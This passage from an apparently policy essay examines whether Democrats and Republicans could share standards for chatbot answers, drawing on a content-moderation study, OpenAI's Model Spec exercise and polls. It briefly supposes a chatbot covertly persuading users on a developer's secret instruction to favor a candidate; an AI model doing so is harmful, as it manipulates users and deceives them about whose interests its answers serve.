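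*Partisan Conflict over Content Moderation Is More Than Disagreement about Facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) tests more directly how partisans apply a principle. The researchers showed Americans false political headlines that favored one party or the other, and asked whether the headlines were accurate and whether social media companies should remove them.

Republicans and Democrats disagreed about removing headlines even when they agreed that the headlines were false. Among people who recognized a headline as false, Republicans were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed and more than twice as likely to call removal censorship. Appel and her colleagues also found some evidence that Democrats were more willing to leave a false headline up when it helped their own party, but the difference in general attitudes toward removal was the stronger result.

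The rule "be accurate" may not work as a shared standard, because two people can accept it, agree that a claim breaks it and still disagree about what should be done about it.

Content moderation is an imperfect parallel for chatbots. Many Republicans object to removing a post because it silences the person who wrote it, but a chatbot that doesn't repeat a false claim removes no one's post. A Republican could oppose removing false headlines and, without contradiction, want ChatGPT to get its facts right, so the parties may be closer on chatbots' answers than on moderation.

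A platform can also leave a post alone, whereas a chatbot has to write something. If a user asks ChatGPT whether a false headline is true, even a refusal is a choice the developer has made about the answer.

The two situations become more alike when a user wants help expressing a false belief. If he asks for a post claiming that a state's voting machines switched thousands of votes, the chatbot could write it, write it with a correction, or refuse. Some people would see a refusal as basic honesty, and others as a company censoring a citizen. The 2023 study suggests that people might divide by party over this even if they all knew the claim was false, but nobody appears to have repeated the study with chatbots.

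In its exercise, OpenAI found a similar problem in its own rules. The Model Spec said the chatbot should generally fulfill requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". OpenAI acknowledges that people could interpret this sentence in many ways and so rank answers differently. One reader might think it covers an essay against vaccination, while another might reply that the essay's main claim isn't an opinion.

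### A shared floor and a full standard

Republicans and Democrats might still agree that chatbots should not invent facts, praise atrocities or covertly persuade users, as a chatbot would if its developer secretly instructed it to favor a candidate. These prohibitions would be a shared minimum. A full standard would also have to cover which claims the evidence has settled, which views deserve space in an answer and when a chatbot may refuse.

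The table separates what researchers have measured in both parties from what we can only infer.

| Rule or attitude | Best evidence | Support in both parties |
|---|---|---|
| Government should keep AI under human control | AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times | Direct, but not about answers |
| Discomfort with a chatbot's help in choosing a candidate | Verasight poll | Direct, but about people's own use |
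| Answers without slant are better | Blind ratings of chatbots' answers | Direct, but readers may disagree about which answers qualify |
| No invented facts | Votes for truthfulness in the 2023 exercise | Inferred |
| No praise of atrocity | Votes against endorsing cruelty, and complaints from both parties about Grok | Inferred |
| No covert persuasion | Votes against deception in the 2023 exercise | Inferred |

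There is no direct evidence that people in both parties accept any of the three prohibitions. The inference that they do is strongest for the rule against inventing facts, because participants in 2023 approved several versions of it and it is hard to think of a group that would oppose it. The rule is also simple to apply in some cases. For example, if a chatbot cites a court decision, people in either party can check whether the decision exists.

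People may agree less about who should be responsible for false content. Verasight asked whether the law should treat an AI system that generates false and harmful political content as a speaker with free-speech protection rather than as a tool people use. Forty-five percent disagreed, 23 percent agreed, and 31 percent took neither side, which suggests that many haven't thought about the question.

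The rule against praising atrocities is easy to apply to the Holocaust but harder to apply to events people disagree about. Some Americans regard the atomic bombing of Hiroshima as an atrocity, while others believe it saved lives by ending the war. If a student asks for the best defense of the bombing, most people would probably want the chatbot to give one. A rule that both parties accept would therefore cover only events that nearly everyone condemns, and it would need an exception for historical argument.

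Covert persuasion has the least support. The public's constitution favors answers that convey clear intentions and don't deceive, and neither party has an obvious reason to defend secret instructions that might favor the other. But a ban on covert persuasion, like the ban on hidden judgments in Trump's order, wouldn't cover unintended slant or a one-sided message that a user requested.

Even a chatbot that met all three requirements could give answers that one party considered unfair. Suppose a user asks for a short post about a murder by an immigrant, and the chatbot gets every detail of the case right. A Republican may think the post is complete, while a Democrat may want a sentence comparing immigrants' crime rates with other people's, because one case could mislead readers. The chatbot hasn't invented anything, praised anything or hidden its purpose, so the requirements don't settle the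 dispute. Both readers might have voted for the public's principle that answers should be balanced and reflect all sides.

Huang and colleagues suggest that future exercises have participants judge particular answers as well as general rules. If researchers also recorded each participant's party, they could apply the same scoring to both and see whether Democrats and Republicans who accept the same rule also agree on whether an answer breaks it. Suppose 95 percent of each party supports a rule against misleading answers, which gives it a score of 0.90. If 70 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans then say that the post about the murder breaks the rule, that verdict scores only 0.14, and the opposite verdict can score no more than 0.24 (0.3 × 0.8).
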